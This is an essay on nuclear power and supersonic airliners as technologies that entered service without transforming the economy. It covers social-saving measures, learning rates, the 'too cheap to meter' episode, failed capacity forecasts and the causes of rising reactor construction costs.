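# Nuclear Power and Supersonic Airliners: Technologies That Arrived Without Transforming, and What They Suggest About AI

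## What counts as arriving and what counts as transforming

Nuclear power and supersonic passenger flight both worked and entered commercial service, but stayed far smaller than their promoters had forecast. People who doubt that artificial intelligence will remake or endanger the world can cite cases like these, or technologies such as controlled fusion that have never reached the market. Which kind of precedent better supports their view depends on how we define "arriving" and "transforming" and how we measure the difference.

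A nuclear power station is a steam plant that gets its heat from fission. In fission, a neutron splits the nucleus of a uranium-235 atom, releasing heat and two or three more neutrons. Some of these split further nuclei, which keeps the reaction going. Operators hold it steady with control rods, which absorb neutrons. Water or another coolant carries the heat away to make steam, which turns a turbine that drives a generator. From the steam onward, the equipment is much like that of a coal-fired station, and the customer gets the same electricity.

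A supersonic airliner is a passenger aircraft that cruises faster than sound, which travels at about 1,060 kilometres an hour at airliner altitudes. Britain and France built the best-known one, Concorde, which flew commercially from 1976 to 2003. It carried around 100 passengers at about twice the speed of sound and crossed the Atlantic in about half the time of an ordinary jet. Any aircraft flying faster than sound produces a sonic boom, a pressure wave that people on the ground hear along its whole path.

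### Three outcomes

A technology has arrived when it works and is in regular commercial service. Laboratory demonstrations and prototypes do not count. A promised technology that has not yet reached regular service is a case of non-arrival, though it may still arrive later. The standard example is controlled fusion, which would produce heat by joining light nuclei instead of splitting heavy ones.

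A technology that has arrived can be economically marginal, transformative, or somewhere in between. It is marginal if it is in service but holds a small share of its market or adds little to total output. It is transformative if it changes how much an economy produces, or how most people live, well beyond its own industry. A technology can also arrive and later be withdrawn, as Concorde was. A marginal technology can still be well engineered and make money for some of those involved.

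In *Invention and Innovation*, a history of technological disappointments, the energy scholar Vaclav Smil (2023) drew similar distinctions. One chapter covers airships, nuclear fission and supersonic flight, which "were to dominate" and do not. Another covers inventions "we keep waiting for", including travel in near-vacuum tubes (the hyperloop), cereals that fix their own nitrogen, and controlled fusion. In Pictet's interview *Vaclav Smil on overhyped inventions, category errors and missed opportunities*, Smil said that fusion was still decades from profitable commercial use, even after the experimental progress of 2022. A further chapter covers leaded petrol, the insecticide DDT and chlorofluorocarbons, which show that a technology can succeed commercially and still be a mistake, since all three sold extremely well until governments acted against the damage they did.

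The title of Smil's book refers to the distinction between invention and innovation. Invention, as the IET's review of the book explains it, is coming up with something new. Innovation, in Smil's words, is the process of "introducing, adopting, and mastering new materials, products, processes and ideas". A technology can get through one of these steps but not the next. Airlines introduced supersonic travel, for example, but hardly adopted it. Fusion research has produced many inventions but no innovation yet, since nobody sells fusion power.

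Smil's category of inventions that were to dominate includes technologies with very different outcomes. The Kirkus review of *Invention and Innovation* describes them as never quite leaving a niche and being overtaken by cheaper and less dangerous alternatives. That description fits airships and Concorde, but it fits fission poorly. Two generations after the 1950s, fission supplied about 10% of the world's electricity, according to the essay *Why has nuclear power been a flop?*. Smil's 2016 article *"Too Cheap to Meter" Nuclear Power Revisited* more carefully calls nuclear generation a "successful failure". All these technologies fell short of what people expected, so the category groups them by those expectations and only loosely by what they were worth.

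Historians may dislike the phrase "failed technology". Achintya Rao reports in *Exercising caution in the face of techno-optimism* that Smil concedes success often comes from social context, from having the right technology in the right place at the right time. Fuel prices, rival products and regulators, as well as physics, helped determine what became of both reactors and Concorde.

### Market share and forecasts

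The simplest measure is market share, but it depends on how the market is defined. Nuclear power supplies a tenth of the world's electricity but a much smaller share of all energy, because most cars, furnaces and boilers burn fuel directly. Concorde's share of all air travel was negligible, though its share of expensive seats between London and New York was not.

More fundamentally, a technology's market share doesn't measure its value. Robert Fogel (1962), in *A Quantitative Approach to the Study of Railroads in American Economic Growth*, made this argument about railroads, which most historians then regarded as the main driver of American growth. If railroads had been only slightly cheaper than canals and otherwise a perfect substitute, all shippers would have switched and railroads would have been everywhere, but the country would have been barely richer. Chicago Booth Review's *What If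 Railroads Didn't Change the World?* (2013) states the general rule that when one product displaces another, we learn that it had a cost advantage but not how large the advantage was.

A second measure is actual use divided by forecast use. If planners expected 1,000 reactors by some date and utilities built 400, the ratio is 0.4. This is the natural measure of hype, and nuclear power scores badly on it because its early promoters expected it to dominate electricity supply. But the ratio depends on the forecast as well as the technology. If the planners had expected 200 reactors, the same 400 would score 2.0 and count as a success. A technology that nobody forecast has no score, however large its effects. Anyone who picks the forecast afterwards can get almost any ratio by choosing a high or low enough one.

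### Social saving

Economic historians use a third yardstick to get at value directly. The social saving of a technology is what it saves society compared with doing the same job by the next best means. Tim Leunig (2010), in *Social savings*, a survey of the method, gives a formula that comes to this:

social saving = (cost per unit by the old means − cost per unit by the new) × quantity

The quantity is the amount people use once the new technology is in place. Historians usually express the result as a percentage of national income.

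A technology's social saving can differ greatly from its market share. Suppose a country uses 100 billion kilowatt-hours of electricity a year, at 5 cents each. A new kind of power station makes electricity for 4.5 cents and takes over the entire market. The social saving is half a cent times 100 billion, or $500 million a year. Now suppose that a different technology supplies only 5 billion kilowatt-hours a year, all of it to remote mines and islands. Its electricity costs 5 cents, but the alternative there is diesel power at 45 cents. The saving is 40 cents times 5 billion, or $2 billion a year, which is four times the first technology's saving from a twentieth as much electricity.

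Fogel devised the measure to test whether railroads had been indispensable, and according to the economic historian Lance Davis, he fully expected to confirm that they had. He calculated what it would have cost to move the freight of 1890 without them. The saving from railroads depended on the next best means of transport. Leunig reports that if wagons had been the only alternative, the saving would have exceeded a third of national income. With canals and rivers available, the saving on farm products shipped between regions came to about 1%. In a 1964 book, Fogel extended the estimate to other freight and laid out 5,000 miles of canals that Americans might have dug instead, checking the gradients on detailed maps. The upper bound for all freight was 4.7% of national product.

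Later work confirms that the savings from railways depended heavily on the alternative transport available. In Leunig's survey, railways saved roughly 20 to 40% of national income in Mexico and Brazil, which had few canals. Within the United States, the economist Albert Fishlow found that the busy trunk lines accounted for only 8% of the total saving, since most of them ran where good water transport already existed, and the valuable lines were the ones that replaced wagons.

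The method has several faults, which don't all bias its estimates in the same direction. One is that it assumes people would have bought just as much at the old price. Many would have gone without, so the formula overstates the gain, especially for the largest price falls. In an example from Leunig, demand halves whenever the price doubles. If a new technology then cuts the price to a fifth, the true gain to consumers is only 40% of the social saving.

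Another problem is that the formula requires costs, but historians seldom have them and use prices instead. Where governments paid part of the cost, as they did with both reactors and Concorde, a fare or tariff can be well below what society paid. The price of the alternative can also be too low, since the price of coal power leaves out the harm from the smoke. Unlike gross domestic product (GDP), however, the measure can count the hours that a faster journey saves people on holiday, which are a large part of any case for supersonic travel.

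A low social saving in a technology's first decades is also weak evidence about its later ones. Leunig cites an estimate that steam engines were worth about 0.2% of British GDP in 1800, while turnpike roads were worth at least 1.65% in 1815. Few people would conclude that turnpikes mattered eight times as much to Britain as steam, because 1800 was very early for steam.

The most serious objection is that the saving covers only the direct users of a technology and leaves out the effects on the rest of the economy. Hornbeck and Rotemberg (2024), in *Growth Off the Rails*, measured those effects for the American railroads, using county records from the census of manufactures. On average, manufacturers spent about 80 cents on materials, labour and capital for every dollar of revenue. High mark-ups and scarce credit, among other things, kept production below its efficient level. So when a railroad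 opened new markets to a county and its factories produced another $100 of goods, about $20 of that was a gain beyond the cost of making them, which a comparison of freight rates would miss.

Hornbeck and Rotemberg take 2.7% of output, one of Fogel's lower figures, as the direct loss from more expensive transport in a United States without railroads. They find a further loss of 5.5% if the population is held at its 1890 level, for a total of about 8%. When they let the population shrink, on the assumption that many immigrants would not have come, the loss is 27%. In a lecture on this work, *Amplified Gains from Transportation Infrastructure Investments*, Hornbeck (2025) concluded that social savings "are not a meaningful upper bound".

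That conclusion seems right, but the 27% calculation holds each worker's welfare constant, so it reflects a smaller population more than poorer people. The 8% is the better measure of how much richer a technology makes a given number of people. It is still three times the figure that Hornbeck and Rotemberg started from, and large enough to make it hard to defend the claim that railroads hardly mattered.

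The correction is probably much smaller for reactors and Concorde than for railroads. The extra gain arises because cheaper transport led other industries to expand, so a technology with almost no cost advantage would produce little of it. A factory has no reason to produce more when a reactor sells electricity at the same price as a coal station, and most travellers have no reason to fly more often when a faster seat comes at a much higher fare.

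### The learning rate

All these yardsticks describe a technology at one moment. Whether it stays marginal depends a good deal on whether it gets cheaper as producers make more of it. Engineers and economists often find that the cost of a unit follows a power law:

cost is proportional to x^−b

Here x is cumulative production, meaning every unit made so far, and b is a number estimated from the data. The learning rate is the percentage by which unit cost falls each time cumulative production doubles:

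learning rate = 100 × (1 − 2^−b)

If b = 0.322, then 2^−0.322 is 0.80 and the learning rate is 20%. A unit that cost $100 after the first thousand were built would cost $80 after two thousand and $64 after four thousand. The formula doesn't show that experience caused the decline, since cheaper materials or larger factories can lower costs over the same period. If b is negative, the learning rate is also negative, and the cost rises with each doubling. For example, b = −0.14 gives a learning rate of about −10%, so the cost of a $100 unit rises to about $110 after one doubling.

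## The promise of electricity too cheap to meter

In 1954 Lewis Strauss was chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, which ran both the country's nuclear weapons programme and its research on civilian reactors. On 16 September, in a speech to the National Association of Science Writers in New York, he predicted that "our children will enjoy in their homes electrical energy too cheap to meter". In the same sentence he predicted an end to great famines, fast and safe travel by sea and air, and much longer lives. Critics of nuclear power have quoted "too cheap to meter" ever since as proof that the industry promised the impossible. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has used the phrase about machine intelligence.

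Strauss did not say where this electricity would come from, and some in the nuclear industry have argued that he meant fusion, in which case the promise was not about fission. Thomas Wellock, a government historian, examines this argument in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Too Cheap to Meter*. The fullest defence of Strauss came in 1980 from the Atomic Industrial Forum, an industry group. In 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission was secretly funding fusion research, which Strauss championed but could not mention in public. The Forum concluded that he had probably left out the power source on purpose, citing a biographer, former Commission staff and Strauss's son.

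Wellock found no evidence for this in Strauss's papers. The staff suggested that the speech cover current work such as the civilian reactor programme, and the speech itself dealt with the discovery of fission, the uses of its products and the economics of fission power. A few days later, reporters on *Meet the Press* asked Strauss about the quotation and about commercial power from "atomic piles", an early name for fission reactors. He replied that his children and grandchildren would have power too cheap to be metered, like water, and that the day might be "close at hand". When he disclosed the fusion programme in August 1955, he called fusion power a very long-range prospect, stressing "very".

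The view that Strauss meant fusion is hard to reconcile with that broadcast, but he wasn't speaking for the Commission. He told the science writers that a serious government body shouldn't make predictions, and that he would make a few as a private person. Electricity companies disliked his prediction. The trade journal *Electrical World* called the idea a "delusion" that would make it harder to explain costs to customers. James Ramey, a former commissioner, said that nobody had taken it very seriously.

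### What officials and engineers expected

Most people who worked on reactors hoped only to match the price of power from coal. In 1945 James Conant, the president of Harvard, asked a group of experts how long that would take, and their answers ranged from three to 25 years, according to Atomic Insights' *The History of Light Water Reactor Market Dominance*. By 1951 C. G. Suits, the research director of General Electric, was describing atomic power as "expensive power, not cheap power", according to IEER's *Atomic Myths, Radioactive Realities*, an article critical of nuclear power. The article also reports that a number of government and company studies had concluded by 1954 that reactor power would not be cheap.

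The companies that would have to buy the reactors were burning cheap coal and saw no reason to stop. Power Magazine's *Too Dumb to Meter, Part 4* describes their attitude in the early 1950s as complete indifference. Even the government's showpiece, the Shippingport plant in Pennsylvania, had no chance of generating power at an economic cost. *United States Civilian Nuclear Power Policy, 1954-1984*, a Department of Energy history by Holl, Anders and Buck (1986), reports that some people in Washington had reservations about building it for that reason.

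In *Federal Expenditure Policy for Economic Growth and Stability*, the economist Karl Mayer estimated for Congress in 1957 that a large reactor built in the 1960s would produce electricity for about 10 mills (one cent) per kilowatt-hour. He said reactor power that cost more than 10 or 12 mills would be of little interest in the United States, though Europe already had a large market for it at 12 to 15. On the facts available, he thought it "most difficult to prove an economic need" for nuclear energy in the United States.

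The official goal was similarly limited. In a letter to President Kennedy accompanying the Atomic Energy Commission's *Civilian Nuclear Power* (1962), chairman Glenn Seaborg gave it as "competitive nuclear power in high-fuel-cost areas by 1968". The government aimed to match the cost of coal power in places where coal was expensive.

### Why cheap fuel did not mean cheap electricity

The hope behind the slogan came from the amount of energy in uranium. Completely fissioning a kilogram of uranium-235 releases about 80 trillion joules, as much heat as burning about 2,800 tonnes of coal. Natural uranium is only 0.7% uranium-235, and the reactors of the time used less than 1% of the uranium supplied to them. Even so, a kilogram of natural uranium could replace up to about 20 tonnes of coal.

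Many people concluded from this that fuel would almost vanish from the cost of electricity. Gielecki and Hewlett's 1994 article for the U.S. Energy Information Administration, *Commercial Nuclear Electric Power in the United States*, traces this belief to the first studies of reactors. William Laurence, a *New York Times* reporter who heard Strauss speak, wrote that nuclear fuel would become so cheap that only hydroelectric power could compete. The example of hydroelectric power should have been a warning, because dams have no fuel cost and utilities still meter their electricity to recover the cost of building them.

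Uranium made up little of the cost of nuclear electricity in Mayer's estimate. Before any credits, he put the cost at 12 mills per kilowatt-hour: 6 for the plant, 1 for operation and maintenance, and 5 for fuel. Only 1 of the 5 mills for fuel paid for the uranium consumed. The rest paid for manufacturing the fuel elements, reprocessing them after use and financing the stock. Free uranium would therefore have cut the total cost only from 12 mills to 11.

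Mayer then subtracted 2 mills for the plutonium that the plant would produce and could sell, which gave his figure of 10. If the entire fuel cycle had cost nothing after that credit, the plant's power would still have cost 7 mills, the same amount he assumed, for the sake of discussion, that a conventional station would charge with its fuel included.

The same calculation works for any plant. It starts from the overnight cost, which is what the plant would cost if built in one night, so with no interest during construction. The owner has to recover this sum, with interest, over the plant's life. If the interest rate is r and the life is n years, the equal yearly payment is the same as on a mortgage:

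yearly payment = overnight cost × r / (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

A reactor with an overnight cost of $2,000 per kilowatt of capacity, financed at 8% over a 40-year life, would require payments of about $168 a year per kilowatt. If it produces 70% of its maximum annual output, each kilowatt yields 6,132 kilowatt-hours a year, so the capital cost is 2.74 cents per kilowatt-hour. Operation and maintenance add 1.6 cents and fuel adds 0.6 cents, both close to the American averages that Gielecki and Hewlett give for 1992. The overnight cost is also realistic, since plants begun in 1970 and 1971 cost about $1,400 per kilowatt in 1982 dollars, or roughly $2,000 in 1992 dollars.

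| Case (cents per kilowatt-hour) | Capital | Operation and maintenance | Fuel | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 2.74 | 1.60 | 0.60 | 4.94 |
| Free fuel | 2.74 | 1.60 | 0.00 | 4.34 |
| Interest at 5% instead of 8% | 1.90 | 1.60 | 0.60 | 4.10 |
| Output at 90% of the maximum instead of 70% | 2.13 | 1.24 | 0.60 | 3.97 |

Free fuel lowers the cost by only 12%. A cheaper loan or a plant that broke down less often would save more. (The last row keeps yearly spending on operation and maintenance the same, since most of it does not depend on output.) Interest during construction makes fuel an even smaller share of the cost. If the builders spend the money evenly over six years, interest adds about 27% to the capital cost, and capital then makes up 61% of the total. Gielecki and Hewlett give 60 to 70% as typical for capital's share.

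A household would notice even less change, because its bill also covers the wires, the meter and the company's staff. IEER estimates that if nuclear fuel were free, electricity would still cost homes and other small customers 85% as much. Soon after the speech, the president of Cleveland Electric Illuminating called "too cheap to meter" a myth because fuel was such a small part of the bill.

Strauss's comparison with water suggests a more defensible version of his idea. Once a reactor exists, making one more kilowatt-hour costs little, so a company could charge a flat monthly fee and do without meters. But the fee would still have to cover the cost of the reactor. Customers who paid nothing for extra electricity would use more of it at busy times, and the company would need more reactors.

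### Plants sold at a fixed price

The Commission seemed to have reached its goal early when, in December 1963, Jersey Central Power and Light ordered a reactor from General Electric for Oyster Creek in New Jersey, without a government subsidy and in direct competition with fossil fuel. The company expected the reactor to generate electricity for less than 4 mills per kilowatt-hour over its lifetime, according to *Nuclear Power's Growing Pains* from Resources. Six years earlier, Mayer had considered 10 mills reasonable.

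General Electric sold Oyster Creek as a "turnkey" plant, agreeing to design and build the whole station for a firm price, adjustable only for inflation. General Electric therefore carried the risk of cost overruns, which the utility would have carried under an ordinary contract.

The price turned out to be well below the cost. Devanney, in *Where Did the Turnkey Contracts Go*, gives the contract price as $60 million and cites a claim by the nuclear critic Daniel Ford that General Electric spent as much as $90 million. Together, General Electric and its rival Westinghouse built 14 turnkey plants and took significant losses on them, according to Energetics' *Nuclear Industry Innovation Pathway Study* (2017).

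The manufacturers had reasons to accept such losses. General Electric was far richer than any utility, and Invention & Technology's *Nuclear Power* describes the plants as loss leaders that would put the company ahead if a large market developed. Devanney adds that the manufacturers wanted the profitable contracts to supply fuel. This would have been a good bet if reactors had become cheaper with experience. At a learning rate of 20%, a plant that cost $90 million would cost $60 million after fewer than two doublings of cumulative production. Construction costs rose instead, for reasons the next section explains.

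The fixed prices were very effective at winning customers. Utilities ordered no commercial reactors in 1964, seven in 1965 and 20 in 1966, according to the American Nuclear Society's *New Reports No Old Facts Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost*. Within four years of the Oyster Creek announcement they had ordered 75, totaling more than 45,000 megawatts. Most of the later buyers had no price guarantee. Holl and colleagues note that by 1967 utilities were ordering reactors of 800 to 1,100 megawatts, when the newest demonstration plants produced only 450 and 575. The buyers were extrapolating from much smaller reactors and from prices that did not cover costs.

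Some of this was public knowledge at the time. General Electric stopped selling turnkey plants in the United States in 1966, and it conceded in its annual report for that year that earlier commitments "to win customer acceptance of this new technology" were still affecting earnings. The magazine Resources reported this at the end of 1967, along with the experience of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a large federal power producer. In 1966 the Authority had compared bids for its Browns Ferry site in Alabama and estimated the cost of electricity at 2.40 mills per kilowatt-hour for nuclear and 2.90 for coal. A year later its estimate for nuclear power had risen by 15%, and it called the choice between the two "about a standoff". Resources warned that nobody yet had enough operating experience to confirm or disprove the projected costs.

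The boom continued anyway. Utilities ordered an average of 23 units a year from 1965 to 1973, though they later cancelled many of them.

### The capacity forecasts

The Atomic Energy Commission had been fairly cautious about the price of nuclear power but was later much less so about the quantity. In 1962 it expected the United States to have 40 gigawatts of nuclear capacity by 1980, equivalent to roughly 40 large reactors. It also thought reactors could supply as much as two-thirds of the country's electricity by 2000, though it warned that this was optimistic. The actual share in 2000 was about a fifth.

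As orders came in, the Commission raised its forecast for 1980 to 60–90 gigawatts in 1964, 80–110 in 1966, and 120–170 in May 1967. Resources noted that the top of each range tended to become the bottom of the next. The orders behind these revisions were due in good part to turnkey prices, which General Electric had stopped offering by the 1967 forecast.

The longer-range forecasts were higher still. The Atomic Energy Commission's *Nuclear power 1973-2000* (1972) forecast that the United States would have between 825 and 1,500 gigawatts of nuclear capacity by 2000. By December 1974 the range was 850 to 1,400. Goodman and Krymm's *Nuclear Power Growth and Fuel Requirements, 1975-2000* (International Atomic Energy Agency, 1975) gave 3,600 gigawatts as the likely world total for 2000 and 5,300 as the maximum.

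The last column of this table is the ratio of actual to forecast capacity, the measure of hype from the first section.

| Date of forecast | Forecast for | Forecast (gigawatts) | Actual (gigawatts) | Actual divided by forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | United States, 1980 | 40 | 52 | 1.3 |
| 1967 | United States, 1980 | 120–170 | 52 | 0.31–0.43 |
| 1972 | United States, 2000 | 825–1,500 | 98 | 0.07–0.12 |
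| 1974 | United States, 2000 | 850–1,400 | 98 | 0.07–0.12 |
| 1974, revised 1975 | World, 2000 | 3,600–5,300 | 350 | 0.07–0.10 |

Nuclear power exceeded the 1962 forecast for 1980 but fell far short of the same agency's 1967 forecast for that year. The forecasts for 2000 were too high by a factor of eight to fifteen. They are a fairer basis for calling the technology a disappointment, because both the Commission and the international agency made them, and did so after utilities had begun to run large reactors.

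In 1970, forecasters expected the United States to have about 150 gigawatts of nuclear capacity by 1980. By 1974 they expected only 102, an early sign of trouble, yet the range of forecasts for 2000 had hardly changed. One reason was the price of oil, which quadrupled in the winter of 1973–74. Goodman and Krymm calculated that nuclear fuel would cost at most 4 mills per kilowatt-hour, against 16 for fuel oil. A nuclear plant would save about $70 a year on each kilowatt of capacity, enough to make up for its higher construction cost within three or four years. Cheap fuel gave nuclear power a large advantage over oil, though it could not make electricity almost free.

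Forecasters were also used to electricity consumption rising by 7 or 8% a year, and before the oil crisis they expected this to continue for the rest of the century. At 7.5%, consumption would have grown more than sixfold between 1974 and 2000. Goodman and Krymm knew such projections were fragile. They listed finance, licensing and public acceptance among the obstacles, and complained that delays and changing cost estimates had made the outlook for nuclear power "a function of the optimism of the forecaster". Even so, the nuclear capacity they considered likely for 2000 was about ten times what the world had built by then.

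## Why reactors cost more as more were built

Reactors became more expensive as American utilities built more of them, so the manufacturers' bet on fixed-price plants failed. In the early 1970s, an American reactor had an overnight cost of $1 to $2 per watt of capacity, in 2020 dollars. By the late 1980s, it was $4 to $10, according to Shangwei Liu (2025), in *Can China Break Nuclear Power’s Cost Curse*. Costs also rose in most other countries that built reactors, though by less.

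The most detailed study of the rise in American reactor costs is *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction*, by Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues at MIT (2020). The group used data from five decades. They first estimated a learning rate for the whole industry, then divided the cost of one standard plant into 61 accounts to see which had grown. Finally, they modelled the containment building in enough detail to separate the effects of materials, wages and the speed of work.

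### A learning rate of −115%

For the learning rate, Eash-Gates and colleagues compared the overnight costs of 107 American plants, after adjusting for inflation, with the country's cumulative nuclear capacity. The result was −115%. In the formula from the first section, this means:

−115 = 100 × (1 − 2^−b), so 2^−b = 2.15

Each doubling of capacity therefore multiplied the cost by 2.15. If a plant cost $1 billion at the start, one of the same size would cost $9.9 billion after three doublings. But in its cost guidelines, the Generation IV International Forum, a group of governments that develops advanced reactors, recommends assuming that costs fall 6% with each doubling once builders have installed 8 gigawatts of a design. At that rate, the $1 billion plant would cost $830 million after three doublings.

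Eash-Gates and colleagues found that costs rose within each of the four standard designs with more than 8 gigawatts installed in the United States. The first plant was the cheapest in three of them and among the cheapest in the fourth. The researchers looked at each design separately because the industry average could have risen even while each design got cheaper, if utilities kept switching to more expensive reactors.

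This is strong evidence against the idea that costs fall automatically when an industry repeats a design. It is weaker evidence against standardisation, because two American plants with the same reactor could differ in almost everything around it. Each utility chose its own engineering firm, and each firm designed its own buildings, pipework and cabling. An earlier study by Michel Berthélemy and Lina Escobar Rangel found that standardisation lowered costs in both the United States and France.

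Like any learning rate, the −115% doesn't show that experience caused the change in costs, since new safety rules and slower work raised costs over the same years. *Analysis of Stakeholder Involvement in Nuclear Power Plant Cost Overruns* (Forsyth, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) cites two older studies that tried to isolate the effect of experience. The analyst Charles Komanoff found that costs fell by 7% each time an engineering firm doubled the number of plants it had built. The Energy Information Administration, the US government's energy statistics agency, found that builders learned from experience, but the effect was statistically significant only where the utility managed construction itself. Overnight costs at those plants were 35% lower than at plants where the utility hired an outside manager.

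So individual firms probably did get better at building reactors. Their gains were small, and other changes overwhelmed them.

### Engineers, supervisors and rework

To find those other changes, Eash-Gates and colleagues used the Energy Economic Data Base, a set of detailed cost estimates that the Department of Energy updated until 1988. It covers a standard Westinghouse plant and has a separate account for each component or service. An account's share of the overall rise is its increase divided by the total increase. For example, if spending on supervision rose by $100 per kilowatt and the cost of the whole plant rose by $1,000 per kilowatt, supervision's share would be 10%.

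Between 1976 and 1987, nearly every category of reactor construction cost grew, and indirect costs made up 72% of the rise. Indirect costs cover work that supports construction, such as engineering, administration, supervision and testing, while direct costs cover the materials, labour and equipment that go into the plant itself. The largest increases were in engineering at contractors' head offices, on-site supervision, temporary buildings, and payroll insurance and taxes.

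The reactor was the same Westinghouse model throughout, so a better or bigger reactor can't explain the increase. In 1988 the database's compilers attributed it to the growing number of safety regulations, codes and standards, which led designers to keep changing their plans, often after construction had begun. Workers had to tear out finished work and redo it. The compilers also reported that engineers had too little lead time, so crews found pipes and supports in each other's way, that managers were preoccupied with inspections, and that morale was low. This explanation is plausible, but the compilers did not measure how much each problem added to the cost.

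Forsyth and colleagues tried to quantify some of these causes. They compared two versions of a 1,144-megawatt plant from the same database, both entering service in 1987. One represents the median American project of the time, with an overnight cost of $2.53 billion and a construction time of 98 months, and the other represents the few cheapest projects, at $1.46 billion and 72 months. Both groups worked under the same national regulator in the same period, so the written rules can't explain all of the 74% difference in cost.

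The cost gap between the two plants is $1.31 billion, including interest. Forsyth and colleagues attribute 48% of it to rework, 30% to low productivity on site, 18% to extra interest and 4% to late supplies. They hold the designers and managers responsible for 43% of the rework, the regulator for 36% and the construction firms for 21%.

These percentages come from a model and depend heavily on the researchers' assumptions. They assumed that workers on the median project were 75% as productive as those on the good one, a figure they took from a project in Georgia three decades later. The regulator's share of the rework is what remained after they chose values for the other two groups. The comparison between the two plants is more reliable than the division of blame, and it suggests that a well-run project could avoid much of the extra cost even in the 1980s.

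### The containment building

The containment building is the airtight shell of steel and concrete around a reactor. It keeps radioactive material in during an accident and protects the reactor from outside impacts. Its shape is simple and its drawings are public, so Eash-Gates and colleagues could calculate its cost from physical quantities. For each material, their model comes to this:

cost = volume × (price per cubic metre + hourly wage / cubic metres placed per worker-hour)

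Because of the last term, the labour cost depends heavily on the speed of work. If a worker earns $60 an hour and places half a cubic metre of concrete in that time, the labour costs $120 per cubic metre. At a tenth of the speed, it costs $1,200.

From 1976 to 1987 the design of the building did not change, and slower work caused most of the increase in its cost. In 1987 steel workers installed about 40% less per hour than in 1976, and concrete workers about 50% less. Productivity was falling across the American construction industry, but it fell five to six times as fast in nuclear construction, where it dropped sharply just after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania.

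Surveys of construction workers suggest that lost working time was part of the problem. Craft workers were unproductive for 75% of their scheduled hours, mostly because materials or tools had not arrived, work areas were overcrowded, or crews from different trades needed the same space at once. At six plants, missing materials and tools accounted for 27% of the unproductive time. Better planning could have prevented much of the lost time without changing safety rules.

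From 1987 to 2017, costs rose mainly because of a new design, the Westinghouse AP1000. In an emergency, natural air flow helps cool this reactor without the operators doing anything. To let the air circulate, Westinghouse separated the steel shell from the concrete around it, so each had to stand on its own. The steel became five times as thick, which was the largest contributor to the increase, at 70%. The redesign also allowed cheaper steel and faster assembly of the shell, but the extra material cost more than these changes saved.

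Work on the AP1000 projects was also slow. At the two American sites, crews installed steel three to four times more slowly than the rates in industry guidelines, and placed concrete eight to thirteen times more slowly. Factories had made large sections in advance to save time on site, but after lifting a section into place, workers still had to weld it, connect pipes and cables, and pass quality checks.

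Eash-Gates and colleagues then assigned the whole rise from 1976 to 2017 to broader causes. Direct interference from safety measures, such as interruptions for inspections, accounts for about 30%, and research and development, which includes the new design, for roughly another 30%. The remaining 40% or so comes from what they call "worsening despite doing", meaning declines in performance that no regulation directly required.

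The 30% attributed to safety interference probably understates the total effect of regulation. The researchers counted the quality programmes that companies set up to satisfy the regulator as research and development, and safety was one of the aims of the AP1000 design. Inspections may also have contributed to low morale. The figure is still evidence against the view that inspectors caused most of the increase by interfering with the work.

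The containment building's direct cost is only 3 to 4% of a plant's cost. The researchers chose this building partly because they could model it, and it may not be typical. The findings probably apply to the plant's other buildings, which crews put up in similar ways, and structural and site work of all kinds makes up 30 to 50% of a plant's cost. There is less reason to expect the findings to hold for turbines or pumps, which come from factories. The 2017 figures also leave out indirect costs, which mattered most in the earlier period, because the only American project still under way was unfinished.

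### How delay adds interest

Most of these figures are overnight costs, without interest. If spending is even over n years and the interest rate is r, the cost on completion is:

total cost = overnight cost × ((1 + r)^n − 1) / (r × n) × (1 + r)^½

The last factor accounts for builders spending each year's money, on average, in the middle of the year. The table applies the formula to a reactor with an overnight cost of $5 billion and a planned construction time of five years. In the last row, the builders finish the work on time, but the reactor stands idle for six years before it can start.

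| Total cost in billions of dollars | Interest at 4% | Interest at 8% | Interest at 12% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built in 5 years | 5.5 | 6.1 | 6.7 |
| Built in 11 years | 6.3 | 7.9 | 9.9 |
| Built in 5 years, then idle for 6 | 7.0 | 9.7 | 13.3 |

At an 8% interest rate, taking 11 years to build a reactor instead of 5 raises the interest from $1.1 billion to $2.9 billion and the total cost by 29%, even though the builders buy no extra concrete and hire no extra workers. A six-year stoppage at the end of construction adds 59% to the total, because interest then accrues on the entire sum.

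Delay usually raises the overnight cost too, since supervisors, cranes and site offices cost money whether or not work is going ahead. If the 11-year project's overnight cost also rises by 50%, the two increases multiply and the total reaches $11.8 billion, nearly double the original $6.1 billion.

American utilities went through something like this. Eash-Gates and colleagues report that interest made up about 35% of the total cost of plants begun in the mid-1960s and about 65% of the cost of those begun a decade later. The 65% is surprisingly high, since the formula gives only 50% even for an 11-year project at 12% interest. It probably reflects still longer delays, money spent early, or some inflation counted as interest.

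Cheap finance reduces the interest that builds up during a long construction project. EDF, the French state-owned electricity company, began building its Flamanville 3 reactor in Normandy in 2007. In April 2026 it recorded the reactor in its accounts as a completed plant worth €14.98 billion, according to its *Half-year financial report* (2026). Interest made up €3.29 billion of that, or 22%, a small share for a project that took more than 18 years.

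### Vogtle and Hinkley Point C

The slow concrete work in the MIT study took place at Vogtle in Georgia and V.C. Summer in South Carolina, where two groups of utilities were each building a pair of AP1000 reactors. The South Carolina utilities abandoned their project in 2017 after spending $9 billion. Georgia Power and its three partners had expected to pay $14 billion and to start their reactors in 2016 and 2017. Those reactors entered service in July 2023 and April 2024, and EIA's *Plant Vogtle Unit 4 begins commercial operation* (2024) gives Georgia Power's estimate of the total cost as more than $30 billion.

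The total cost depends on what is counted. The Associated Press calculated that the project cost its four owners $31 billion, as reported in WABE's *A second new nuclear reactor is completed Georgia*. Westinghouse, the original contractor, went bankrupt and paid the owners $3.7 billion to leave the project. Including that payment brings the total to nearly $35 billion. S&P Global (2024) notes that the owners' separate financing costs make any total uncertain, and that witnesses before the state's regulators estimated $32 billion to $35 billion or higher.

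Vogtle's overnight cost is even less certain. Liu's figure of more than $15 per watt seems to include interest, because it roughly equals the whole $35 billion divided by the two reactors' 2,228 megawatts. MIT researchers had earlier estimated just under $8 per watt, according to World Nuclear News' *AP1000 remains attractive option for US market, says MIT*. They calculated that the next AP1000 should cost $4.30 per watt and the tenth after it $2.90. That drop implies a learning rate of roughly 11%, which no American design has shown.

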